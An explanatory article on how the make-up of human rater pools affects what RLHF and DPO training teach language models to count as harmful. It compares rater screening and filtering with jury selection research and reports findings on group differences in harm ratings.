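# How the choice of human raters shapes what an AI model learns to treat as harmful

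## How raters' choices teach a model what counts as harm

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, first learn to continue text by training on a vast amount of writing. At that stage, a model will reproduce abuse or dangerous instructions about as readily as anything else in that writing. Developers therefore train it further on human judgments. People called raters (many studies say annotators or labelers) mark which of the model's answers are harmful, or which of two is better, and the developer adjusts the model toward the answers they favor. All the people whose ratings or comparisons are used to train or test a model make up its feedback pool.

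People disagree about harm, so what a model learns to treat as harmful may depend on who the raters are. How large this effect is and who the raters should be are unsettled questions. Research on juries is relevant to both, because psychologists and legal scholars have spent decades studying how the composition of a small group affects its decisions.

### One answer, two ratings

Suppose a wheelchair user asks a chatbot how to prepare for a job interview. The chatbot gives sound advice but first calls her an inspiration for applying at all. One rater thinks the remark is kind and marks the answer safe. Another marks it harmful because treating a job application as a feat implies that nobody expected much of her.

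The example is invented, but such disagreements are common. *DisaBench* (2026) tests how language models handle disability. It contains 525 answers from three models (Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, xAI's Grok-3 and Microsoft's Phi-4) to 175 prompts, 81 of them benign and the rest adversarial. Two raters labeled each answer harmful or safe without knowing which model had produced it, and they disagreed on 143 answers, or 27.2%. As a group, the raters had expertise in accessibility, inclusive design and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad output), and lived experience of mobility, neurodiversity, mental health and low vision. A fifth rater, with red-teaming expertise, then decided the disputed cases.

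Handing disputes to a fifth rater is one example of an aggregation rule, the method that turns several people's ratings into a single signal. A different fifth rater would presumably have settled some of the 143 disputes the other way. The labels in *DisaBench* are used to test models, but such labels can also be used to train them. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in this training, which is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). First, raters rank or label answers. Where several people rated the same item, the developer then aggregates their judgments. Next, the developer fits a second model to predict the judgments. Finally, the developer uses those predictions to train the main model further.

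### From the ratings to a changed model

Call the interview answer with the remark x, and the same advice without it y. A rater who compares them and picks y has produced one item of preference data: a record of which answer a rater judged better, or of how the rater scored each. From many thousands of such records the developer trains a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer as input and returns a number, the reward r. The standard link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

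P(x preferred to y) = σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer whose reward is one point higher has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is two points higher has an 88% chance. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would leave these probabilities unchanged.

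Fitting the reward model means finding rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) does this in the usual way, by minimizing the average of −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all records. Each record pushes the two rewards apart in proportion to the probability the model currently gives to the opposite choice. A choice the model already predicted with 95% confidence therefore moves the rewards a tenth as much as one it predicted with 50% confidence. If one rater picks y and another picks x, their records push the rewards in opposite directions, and the best fit to those two records alone gives x and y equal rewards.

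The formula does not identify the rater. A rater's age, religion or experience of disability can affect the result only through their choices, and the finished reward model contains no record of who made them.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the main model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the main model's parameters toward answers that score well. Raters don't need to see these new answers, because the reward model extrapolates from the pairs they saw earlier. If answers like y score higher, the main model will tend to drop the remark about inspiration, and perhaps similar remarks to blind or deaf users that no rater ever read.

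Some developers train a separate model to score harm. Dai and colleagues, at Peking University, had crowdworkers check each answer against 14 categories of harm and label it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The workers then ranked pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The two rankings can conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed explanation ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness. The researchers used the helpfulness rankings to train a reward model and the harm judgments to train a cost model, whose output should be above zero for a harmful answer and below zero for a safe one. They then trained the language model to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost under a limit, using a penalty that grew whenever the cost exceeded that limit. In such a system, the two raters of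 the interview answer disagree about whether its cost should be above or below zero, and whichever label prevails also moves the boundary for similar answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular alternative to RLHF, uses neither a reward model nor reinforcement learning. The developer applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the language model itself, replacing r with the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's current probability and its probability before DPO training, times a constant. Training on each record then directly makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one. The raters' choices matter just as much as in RLHF, with fewer steps between them and the finished model.

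### Who supplies harm judgments in late 2026

The leading laboratories still use contracted crowd workers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, says the company engages workers through data-work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The passage covers fair pay and safe working conditions but doesn't give the workers' number, countries or backgrounds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) lists human-preference data among the training material, along with reinforcement learning from "human and critic feedback", where the critic is usually another model. OpenAI's April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 lists material from "human trainers" among the sources of training data.

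These descriptions are thin and used to be fuller. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among annotators, cites an analysis finding that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whose judgments a commercial model reflects, and mostly have to study the effect of rater composition in pools that researchers have assembled.

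Developers hire specialists for difficult subjects. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes how OpenAI drew on more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners for its work on psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance on AI. They came from a network of nearly 300 clinicians who had practiced in 60 countries. Some wrote ideal answers, some rated the safety of answers from different models, and others analyzed responses or gave general advice. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), which builds on Meta's Llama 3 models, expert annotators marked safety violations in pairs of answers, and those pairs trained the safety reward model. The consortium behind the Polish model family *PLLuM* (2025) used both its own members and a contractor's staff as annotators, and sent ethically complex samples to experts with legal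 awareness.

AI graders that follow written rules now do much of the scoring. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a method OpenAI used for GPT-5, in which each answer to a safety-related prompt gets two scores between 0 and 1. The safety score s measures how well the answer keeps to the company's written policy for that type of content, and the helpfulness score h measures how useful it is to the user. The reward is their product, h × s. An answer that scores 0.9 for helpfulness but only 0.5 for safety, because it sits on the border of the policy, earns 0.45. A more guarded answer that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety earns a higher reward, 0.6. The training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) likewise refers to models that follow "specific guidelines and model policies" and does not mention raters,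 so it is unclear whether any took part.

When an automated grader scores answers against a written policy, much of the human judgment comes from the people who write the policy. Before GPT-5, OpenAI's rule on illicit behavior depended on whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The company then replaced it with a rule based on whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harmful action. That changed the line between safe and unsafe for every answer the grader scored, without any rater having to compare answers. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that even when humans annotate, a project manager or a paying client often selects the values they apply.

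People also check the graders, so it still matters who those people are. When OpenAI introduced an early version of rule-based scoring, in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), the human evaluators were researchers on the team who knew the policy closely. They could judge whether the system followed the rules, but were poorly placed to judge whether people outside the company would find the rules right. Yuan and colleagues gave outside reviewers 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, each with two answers. Three to five reviewers judged each comparison, and none of them saw the policy. They rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, against 85% for the earlier model o3, in line with the automated result. Yuan and colleagues take these ratings to reflect "general public perceptions of safety", but they recruited the reviewers from a group with a strong record on knowledge-worker tasks,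 which is not a representative sample of the public.

Google DeepMind staff review content that automated safety tests have flagged. For Gemini 3 Pro, they concluded that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or "not egregious". A different group of reviewers might have disagreed about what counts as egregious.

### What juries add to the picture

Developers and data platforms screen raters, much as courts screen jurors, though by different means. A court summons a larger group than it needs, the jury pool, and the judge or the lawyers question its members in a stage known as voir dire. They can remove a person for cause, such as knowing the defendant, and in many American courts each side may also strike a limited number of people without giving a reason. Those who remain form the seated jury. They hear the evidence, the judge explains the law to them, and they withdraw for deliberation,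 the discussion before a joint decision.

A rater who disagrees with all the others cannot block the group's judgment. If the ratings are combined by majority vote, that rating has no effect on the result, and if they are averaged, it shifts the result slightly. A lone juror has more power in an American criminal trial for a serious offense, where the verdict must be unanimous and one holdout can cause a hung jury.

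Courts rarely let researchers listen to deliberations, and they do not form juries to suit an experiment. Much of the evidence therefore comes from mock juries, groups that researchers recruit to judge a simulated trial, usually with discussion. Researchers can choose who is in each group and give every group the same case, but the trial is less realistic because the verdict cannot send anyone to prison.

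Composition can change a jury's decision by three routes:

- **Different opinions.** Jurors from different backgrounds may lean toward different verdicts before anyone speaks. A private ballot at the start of deliberation would show it.
- **Different information.** One juror may know how a neighborhood, a trade or a police practice works and tell the others. Researchers can record the discussion and count which facts come up.
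- **Different behavior in mixed company.** The same juror may weigh the evidence more carefully, or hold back an opinion, depending on who else is in the room. To detect this, researchers compare similar people in uniform and in mixed groups.

Raters who work alone have only the first of these routes. The rater who objected to "inspiration" may have heard the word from strangers all her life, but the other rater never learns that, because her label doesn't include her reasons. The two also never meet, so being in each other's company can't change how they rate. A few projects come closer to a jury. Annotators for *PLLuM* received individual reports and attended group debriefings, where they could discuss errors and unclear cases. But the aim was to get them to read the guidelines the same way, whereas nobody guides a jury toward a set answer. Findings about discussion or mixed company therefore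 apply to raters only if the developer gives them some way to meet.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Raters help set a standard that a model then applies to millions of answers. A jury, by contrast, applies the law, as the judge explains it, to one case, and its verdict doesn't bind later trials. The clinicians who compared OpenAI's models reviewed a little over 1,800 responses, but the behavior they helped assess reaches every user whose conversation shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its users have such a conversation in any given week.

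One eccentric rater among thousands has little effect, because individual quirks tend to cancel out. A leaning that most of the pool shares does not cancel out, however many raters the developer adds, and the trained model will repeat it whenever a similar prompt comes up. In a feedback pool, differences between groups of raters therefore matter most.

Juries and raters also share a weakness, since neither usually has an independent record of the right answer. New evidence sometimes exposes a wrongful conviction, but for most verdicts nobody can look up what happened. Some questions about harm can be partly checked, such as whether instructions for a weapon would work, but no laboratory test can show whether a remark demeans disabled people.

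According to Coyne, how to judge ratings without such a record depends on the raters' role. They may apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time for, and then a rater who departs from the designers' sample answers has made a mistake. They may supply evidence about a fact or about what a community believes. Or they may hold a share of authority, as a representative body whose decision counts because of who its members are. Developers commonly check ratings by how often raters agree. Agreement is a sensible measure when all the raters are aiming at the same fact or company policy, but not when the pool is there to reflect a divided public, because a faithful pool would then disagree. OpenAI's clinicians reached the same conclusion about an answer 71% to 77% of the time, but that figure alone doesn't show whether the disagreements came from error or from a real division within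 the profession.

Some disagreement may come from how raters react to a prompt's wording, rather than from error about harm or a difference in values. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports an analysis of harm ratings in which prompts with the same dangerous content but different wording received scores as much as 100 points apart. The raters seem to have responded to the wording, perhaps because they lacked the knowledge to assess how dangerous the content was. A gap between two groups of raters is therefore weak evidence that their values differ until someone has checked that each group would give the same answer twice.

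The choice of standard also determines whose disagreement counts. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) observe that alignment often merges differing judgments into a single reward signal, and they ask anyone claiming success to state whose preferences define it. For the interview answer, the group could be the general public, the residents of one country or people who use wheelchairs, and a model that satisfies one may still fail another.

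## How people get into a pool, and who is left out

The people a model should satisfy can influence it only if they get into the feedback pool. Developers fill these pools much as courts fill jury pools. Both start from a list of names, invite some of the people on it, question those who respond and remove some. Others leave on their own. Each stage can change the mix of people, even when nobody intends it to.

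### Lists and invitations

American courts usually take potential jurors' names from voter registration records, and many states add driver's license, tax or utility records. *On the Obstacles to Jury Diversity* (2009), published in The Jury Expert, reports that people with low incomes and members of racial minorities are less likely to appear in such records, and that outdated lists miss renters and others who move often. In one North Dakota district, only 17% of eligible Native Americans living on reservations had voted in an election, and the court summoned only one of them all year. Clerical errors can also skew a list. Atlantic County, New Jersey, failed to delete duplicates when it merged two sets of records, which made 40% of the people on its list twice as likely as the rest to receive a summons.

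More people drop out after the summons goes out. Letters to non-white residents come back undelivered more often. A questionnaire then rules out people for poor English, a felony record, lack of transport or financial hardship, all of which are more common in some groups than in others. A 1998 study cited in the article found that as many as 80% of people in some cities failed to report.

Raters come from whoever has signed up with a platform or a vendor, and the developer can narrow that group further. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (Goyal, Rosen and colleagues, 2022) found that raters' identities affect how they judge abusive comments. The researchers, who worked at Google, designed their pools to differ by race and sexual orientation, but they asked their vendor for English-speaking raters in the United States aged 18 to 35, so nobody over 35 was included.

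Rating work is voluntary, so pay and interest affect who accepts it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, asked professionals to volunteer to check labels on synthetic examples. It received 15 submissions in 11 languages. Four languages had two submissions each, and for each of the other seven, a single submission represented all the language's speakers.

### Screening jurors for an opinion

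In American death-penalty cases, courts openly remove prospective jurors who say they could never vote for a death sentence, a practice called death qualification. Because the same jury traditionally decides guilt and then the sentence, death qualification also excludes these people from deciding guilt.

Death qualification excludes jurors for their views on the death penalty, but it also changes the racial mix of the jury pool. Fitzgerald and Ellsworth (1984), in *Due Process vs. Crime Control*, interviewed a random sample of eligible jurors in Alameda County, California. According to Capital Punishment in Context's *Death Qualification*, they found that the rule excluded about 25% of Black people and 15% of white people.

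Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth (1984), in *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict*, tested how the absence of these people affects a trial. They showed 288 adults a two-and-a-half-hour video of a murder trial. The defendant had stabbed a man outside a bar, and the two sides disputed whether he had acted in self-defense. Under the rule then in force, 258 of the participants could have served in a death-penalty case and 30 could not. The researchers had already turned away anyone who said they could not judge guilt fairly, so a court would have accepted the 30 in other trials.

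Before any discussion, 77.9% of the 258 favored convicting the defendant of murder or manslaughter, compared with 53.3% of the 30. After an hour of deliberation, the figures were 86.3% and 65.5%. But leaving out the 30 raises the average before discussion by only 2.6 percentage points, from 75.3% for all 288 people to 77.9%. Someone who checked only the average could easily overlook the exclusion.

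To test whether the loss affects discussion, the researchers compared nine juries made up only of people who could have served with ten that included two to four who could not. They dropped a tenth uniform jury because one member had recently starred in *Twelve Angry Men* and dominated the deliberation with arguments from the play. Members of the mixed juries later answered 9.18 of 14 questions about the evidence correctly, against 8.54 in the uniform juries, and found the police eyewitness less believable. The 30 people who could not have served did not have significantly better memories than the others, and the results were the same when the researchers compared only the jurors who could have served. Something about the mixed discussions therefore seems to have helped everyone. It did not help with the law, since both kinds of jury scored a little under 12 out of 18 on a true-false test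 of the judge's instructions.

The gain in memory is small, and it is less certain than the published statistics suggest, because they appear to count each juror as an independent case. Jurors who sat together had heard the same discussion, and there were only 19 discussions. No jury reached a verdict within the hour, so the experiment cannot show whether mixed juries would acquit more often.

*Death Penalty Attitudes and Conviction Proneness* (Thompson, Cowan and colleagues, 1984) suggests that the two groups may have voted differently because they interpreted the same evidence differently or because they required different amounts of it to convict. Cowan's team had asked participants how probable guilt must be to justify conviction, and the two groups' average answers were almost identical, at 86.4% and 86.2%. This measure is crude, but it suggests that the groups differed in how they interpreted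 the evidence. Two raters who disagree about the "inspiration" remark could likewise differ in what they think it implies, or in how bad an implication must be before they call it harmful.

Screening may also change the people who pass. Haney (1984), in *Examining Death Qualification*, argues that the questions themselves bias jurors. If a judge asks at length about punishment before the trial begins, jurors may infer that the defendant is probably guilty.

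### Screening raters for agreement

Developers have also screened raters' opinions by checking how often candidates agree with the developer's staff. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The team chose labelers partly for how often they agreed with researchers about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75%. It also asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt able to judge, because it wanted a team that could together recognize sensitive content in many areas. These aims can conflict, because a candidate who knows a community well may flag a remark that the researchers considered harmless, which lowers the candidate's agreement score.

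Meta set a higher bar for *Llama 2* (2023). One test had 42 questions, some of them on sensitive topics, and candidates had to agree with the company's criteria on 80% of the answers. Another had 31 questions about the quality of answers, and candidates had to match the preferences of Meta's team on more than 26. Someone who disagreed with the team on only five answers, for example ones concerning disabled people, would have failed.

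A cutoff like this can turn a modest difference between groups into a large one. Suppose members of one group each have a 90% chance of agreeing with the team on any given question, and members of another have an 80% chance. If the questions are independent, about 81% of the first group will pass the 31-question test but only 23% of the second. If equal numbers apply, the first group will outnumber the second in the pool by more than three to one. These probabilities are invented, but any strict test of agreement will have a similar effect if the groups differ on the questions asked.

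Goyal and colleagues took precautions against this. They gave their vendor 50 screening questions and required 75% accuracy, and the vendor chose the candidates with the highest scores. The researchers left out ambiguous examples about the groups they were studying, because including them would have meant declaring one answer correct. The vendor still favored people whose idea of toxicity, judged by the remaining questions, was closest to the researchers'. Candidates also saw an explanation whenever they got a question wrong, so they learned the researchers' standard as they took the test.

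Most current practice is not public. In *Decoding Alignment*, Chalkidis (2025) searched the public documents for six model families, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama, and found limited detail on how developers select and train annotators or how annotators' backgrounds might affect the data. OpenAI's GPT-5 reviewers had strong work records, which suggests they were selected for past performance, but it is unclear who judged that performance. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the tests used in 2022 and 2023 are still typical.

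### Removal and the reasons people give

Lawyers may use peremptory strikes to remove potential jurors without giving a reason, but *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986) barred prosecutors from striking jurors because of their race and required them to justify suspicious strikes. The effect seems to have been small. A study of 317 capital trials in Philadelphia between 1981 and 1997, cited in The Jury Expert, found that prosecutors disproportionately struck Black jurors and that the decision made no visible difference. Grosso and O'Brien (2012) examined the trials of everyone on North Carolina's death row in July 2010 and found that prosecutors had struck eligible Black jurors at about 2.5 times the rate of others.

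In Jefferson Parish, Louisiana, where 23% of the population was Black, 10 of the 18 juries that imposed death sentences over about two decades had no Black member. If the parish had drawn 12 residents at random for each jury, about 4% of juries would have had no Black member. These figures do not show how much of the difference came from strikes and how much from the source list and death qualification.

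An experiment suggests why requiring reasons achieves so little. In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007), college students, law students and practicing attorneys took part in a simulated jury selection. As Morrison describes it in *Negotiating peremptory challenges*, participants played a prosecutor with one strike left and had to remove one of two candidates. The first was familiar with police misconduct. The second was skeptical of statistics, a drawback in a case that relied on DNA evidence. Some participants read that the first candidate was Black and the second white, and others read the reverse.

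Participants struck the first candidate 77% of the time when he was Black and 53% when he was white. They struck the second 47% of the time when he was Black and 23% when he was white, so being Black raised each candidate's risk of removal by 24 percentage points. Yet 96% of participants gave police misconduct or statistics as their most important reason. Both were real drawbacks, so a judge who heard either reason in a single case would have had little ground to reject it, and the influence of race is visible only when many decisions are compared.

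Lawyers can occasionally compare rejected jurors with similar jurors who were kept in the same trial. *It's Still About Race* describes *Miller-El v. Dretke*, in which prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 Black members of the jury pool. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction after lawyers compared those people's answers with the answers of white jurors whom the prosecutors had kept despite similar drawbacks. The size of the bias also varies. In *The Influence of Racial Bias on Jury Selection*, a student thesis, 336 people playing a prosecutor were only slightly more likely to strike a Black juror, and a warning beforehand eliminated the difference.

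A developer who removes a rater for low agreement also has a neutral reason. The score is accurate and the same rule applies to everyone, but the rule may still remove more raters from one group than another. As with strikes, nobody can detect this from a single removal. The developer would have to compare removal rates between groups, which requires knowing which groups its raters belong to.

### Telling carelessness from dissent

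Some filtering is necessary because some raters click through without reading. In DICES-350, a set of safety ratings, quality checks flagged 19 of the 123 raters, or 15%. Agreement can be a fair test of effort when questions have right answers. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used 30 hired workers to judge debates between AI models about questions with known answers. It removed the quarter who agreed least with the consensus, along with anyone who gave poor explanations. Ranking the workers by accuracy afterward gave nearly the same order as ranking them by agreement.

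Harm ratings have no answer key, and carelessness is only one reason raters disagree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists others: unclear guidelines, missing context, ambiguous text, and differences in perspective that depend partly on social background.

In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) measured how often common filters mistake dissent for carelessness. They needed datasets in which earlier researchers had identified careless raters by other means, such as attention checks and manual review, but kept their answers. Only two of the 22 datasets they considered qualified: DICES-350 and a survey of 207 crowdworkers, 40 of whom had been flagged. They tested three scores. Cohen's kappa measures how often a rater agrees with each of the others, corrected for chance. CrowdTruth also measures agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items.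 MACE is a statistical model that estimates how often each rater gives the true answer rather than answering carelessly.

The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2% to 4% of raters. In DICES-350, 4% is about five people, so most of the 19 stayed in. When the researchers removed more, the filters increasingly cut genuine raters with unusual opinions, and average ratings drifted away from those of the careful raters. On the crowdworker survey, no filter classified raters more accurately than keeping everyone.

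The filters do badly because careless raters' answers are not very random. Most careless raters gave answers that looked like anyone else's, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. If most content is safe, someone who always clicks "safe" will usually agree with the majority and score better than a careful rater who sees harm that others miss. Fleisig and colleagues recommend adding other evidence, such as the time spent on each item and test questions with undisputed answers. Both can expose inattention without penalizing raters for their opinions.

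Another approach is to compare raters with their own group. *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) modifies MACE so that each item can have a different true label for each group of raters. The model assumes that a rater either gives the group's label or ignores it and answers from habit, with a probability that varies from person to person. If disabled raters consistently call a remark harmful and others don't, the model keeps both labels, but it gives little weight to a person whose answers fit no pattern.

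The researchers tested this on simulated data with 150 raters, 20% of them from a minority, and 500 items with five ratings each. The model's estimates of how careful each rater was correlated with the truth at 0.81, compared with 0.58 for MACE. The model was less accurate about the minority's labels than the majority's, mainly because some items had too few minority raters. The simulation also made careless raters answer at random, which Fleisig and colleagues found to be the easy case. The model assumes that careful members of a group all agree, so a disabled rater who thought the "inspiration" remark harmless could look careless if other disabled raters objected to it.

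### Dropping out and working conditions

Raters can usually stop whenever they want, and those whom a type of content has hurt before may be the most likely to do so. If they do, the remaining ratings will understate the harm. Suppose 100 people are asked to rate a message that mocks a minority, and 20 of them belong to that minority. If everyone responds, 16 of those 20 and 24 of the other 80 call it harmful, which is 40% overall. If ten of the 16 find the message too distressing and skip it, only 30 of the remaining 90 raters call it harmful, or 33%.

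There seem to be no published figures on how many raters leave for this reason or which groups they come from. Participants in *How I Aligned Your Model* could skip an item or stop at any time, and the paper's percentages count skipped items in the total. In the invented example, that method would give 30% harmful and 10% skipped. Readers could then see that judgments were missing, though not what those judgments would have been.

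Developers can also try to keep people from leaving. *How I Aligned Your Model* limited session length and pointed participants to counseling. Goyal and colleagues gave raters a chatroom for support and chose comments so that no more than 30% scored above a set level on an automated toxicity measure. This limit protects raters but leaves developers with fewer judgments about the worst material.

Raters who stay may be affected as well. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that sustained stress changes which answers raters prefer. The paper offers a plan for testing this hypothesis but no results. Under this hypothesis, the reward in the Bradley-Terry formula depends on the rater's state at the time, and the reward model learns from ratings made in a mixture of states. Suppose a rested rater would give one answer a reward one point higher than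 another, and so choose it 73% of the time, while an exhausted rater sees no difference and chooses it 50% of the time. If half the ratings come from each state, the answer will be chosen about 62% of the time overall, and the reward model will learn a gap of roughly half a point.

Like other individual quirks, such effects would largely cancel out if they varied at random, but not if a whole workforce worked under the same quotas or saw the same disturbing material for months. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labeling, and much less from ranking answers. Preference datasets rarely record breaks, workload or what a rater saw earlier, so outsiders would find the idea hard to check.

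### Small panels drawn from a balanced pool

Even if a pool has the intended mix of people, the raters of each item won't always match it, because usually only a few members of the pool rate each item. If a group makes up a share p of a large pool, and the developer picks n raters at random for an item, the chance that at least one belongs to the group is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Group's share of the pool | 3 raters | 5 raters | 6 raters | 12 raters |
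|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | 74% | 93% |

A group that makes up 10% of the population would be absent from more than a quarter of randomly drawn 12-person juries. With three randomly chosen raters per item, it would be absent from almost three-quarters of the items and hold a majority on fewer than 3%. In OpenAI's review of GPT-5, where three to five people judged each comparison, random assignment would have included a member of such a group in 27% to 41% of the comparisons. Making the pool larger would not change these odds, since they depend on the group's share and the number of raters per item. For a 95% chance of including at least one member, the developer would need 29 raters on every item.

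The developer could instead assign one member of the group to every panel of three. The group, which is 10% of the pool, would then supply a third of all the ratings, and each member would have to rate 4.5 times as many items as each of the other raters. If the items mock or threaten the group, its members would also see far more of the distressing material. In DICES-350, all 123 raters judged all 350 items, which took 43,050 ratings instead of the 1,050 needed for three raters per item.

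## How much judgments of harm differ between groups of people

Leaving a group out of a rating panel changes the labels only to the extent that its members would have judged the content differently from the other raters. Jury researchers have found that jurors broadly agree on some questions and clearly divide on others, even before they begin to talk.

### Shared outrage, scattered awards

American civil juries can order a defendant to pay punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Critics have long complained that the amounts are unpredictable. To find out why, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998), in *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards*, gave personal injury cases to people eligible for jury service. They collected judgments of how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be and how many dollars the defendant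 should pay.

People largely agreed about outrage and punishment, but their dollar awards varied widely. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997), a less technical account of the study, used the answers of its 899 participants to simulate juries made up entirely of white, Black, male, female, poor or wealthy people. The simulated juries ranked the cases in a similar order, but the participants did not deliberate.

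Dollar awards have no upper limit, and people have no shared way to convert outrage into money. Two people who agree that a company behaved appallingly may therefore choose awards of $200,000 and $20 million. Anyone who saw only the awards would infer a moral disagreement that doesn't exist. Harm ratings can mislead in the same way, though less severely because rating scales have a maximum.

The agreement may not extend to every kind of harm. All the cases concerned products that had injured people, and Sunstein and colleagues left open whether people would agree as much about sexual harassment or racial discrimination. People also agreed more on how to rank the cases than on what scores to give them. Exxon paid for the research. A company that may face punitive awards has an interest in showing that such awards are erratic, but no obvious interest in showing that different groups feel the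 same outrage.

Sexual offenses divide jurors more. *Gentlewomen of the Jury*, a review, reports that in trials for sexual assault and child sexual abuse, men and women differ in how they see the defendant's guilt and the victim's blame, and in the judgments they reach. Golding, Bradshaw and colleagues (2007) ran a mock trial for child sexual assault. Before deliberation, men favored the defense's arguments and women favored the prosecution's. The review also reports that women are significantly less likely than men to support the death penalty, so death qualification probably excludes more women than men.

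Mitchell, Haw and colleagues (2005) combined the results of many mock-juror experiments on racial bias, which they defined as treating defendants of another race differently from defendants of one's own. They found a small but statistically significant effect, which was larger under certain conditions. Their measure depends on whether juror and defendant are of the same race, so it could detect bias even if Black and white jurors convicted equally often overall.

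A relevant attitude can be associated with a much larger gap. In the experiment by Cowan and colleagues, support for conviction differed by almost 25 percentage points between people with different views on the death penalty.

### Ratings of AI-generated images

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) measured how harm ratings differ between groups. Its dataset, DIVE, contains ratings of 1,000 AI-generated images, each shown with the prompt that produced it. The team, at Google and Google DeepMind, recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, one for every combination of two genders, three generations and five ethnicities. After attention checks, 637 raters remained. Each rated about 50 images on a scale from 0 (not at all harmful) to 4 (completely harmful), giving one score for how harmful they found the image and another for how harmful they thought others would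 find it.

The averages below come from *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same project with 630 raters.

| Raters | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| Men | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Black | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| South Asian | 1.04 | 1.36 |
| East Asian | 0.91 | 1.24 |
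| Latinx | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| White | 0.77 | 1.15 |
| Gen Z (18 to 27) | 0.97 | 1.28 |
| Millennial (28 to 43) | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Gen X (44 and over) | 0.96 | 1.27 |

In their ratings of harm to self, Black and White raters differ by 0.43 points, about a tenth of the scale. Women and men differ by 0.23 points, and the generations hardly differ.

The researchers also estimated the probability that a rating from one group would be higher than a rating from another, where 0.5 means no difference and a tie conventionally counts as half. The estimate was 0.55 for women over men, 0.57 for Black over White raters and 0.503 for Gen Z over Gen X. If ratings followed a bell curve, the first two figures would correspond to gaps of about 0.18 and 0.25 standard deviations. Psychologists usually call a gap of 0.2 small. All three differences were statistically significant, but with about 32,000 ratings, even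 a negligible difference can be significant.

DIVE's images come from a public contest to find harmless-looking prompts that produce harmful pictures, and the researchers favored images that had split five trained raters. Either all five raters or none had called the image unsafe for 78% of the contest's full collection, but for only 42% of the 1,000 images in DIVE. A developer who collected ratings of a model's ordinary output would probably see less disagreement.

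### Harm to oneself and harm to others

Every group expected others to find the images more harmful than they did themselves. When estimating others' views, men raised their scores more than women did, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.23 to 0.09. White raters also raised their scores more than Black raters did, and that gap fell from 0.43 to 0.20.

One likely reason is that the second question asks everyone about roughly the same people. Raters who react differently to an image can still make similar guesses about how the public will react. *Just a strange pic* (Wang, Díaz and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 5,372 comments from DIVE's raters and found that many raters considered harm to others more than harm to themselves. One rater wrote that an image of a man asleep under red paint "could be seen as violent by some people" but pointed out that the description mentioned paint, not blood.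 The comments are weak evidence at best, because they were optional and a third of the raters left none.

Wang and colleagues tested another explanation, that women and non-White raters were more sensitive to images of people like themselves. This would raise their scores for harm to self and narrow the gap between those scores and their higher scores for harm to others. The researchers removed the 350 images that were sexual or concerned gender and repeated the comparison. Women's gap was still smaller than men's, by 0.140 points instead of 0.155. Removing 200 images about race or nationality made just as little difference to the comparison between White and non-White raters. Sensitivity to images of the raters' own group therefore doesn't explain the pattern, and its cause is still unknown.

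The wording of the question can change how much the make-up of the rater pool matters. If a developer asks only whether an answer is harmful, some raters may report their own reaction and others may predict the public's. In DIVE, the gap between Black and White raters changed by about half depending on which of these two judgments they gave.

### A reliable gap that predicts individuals badly

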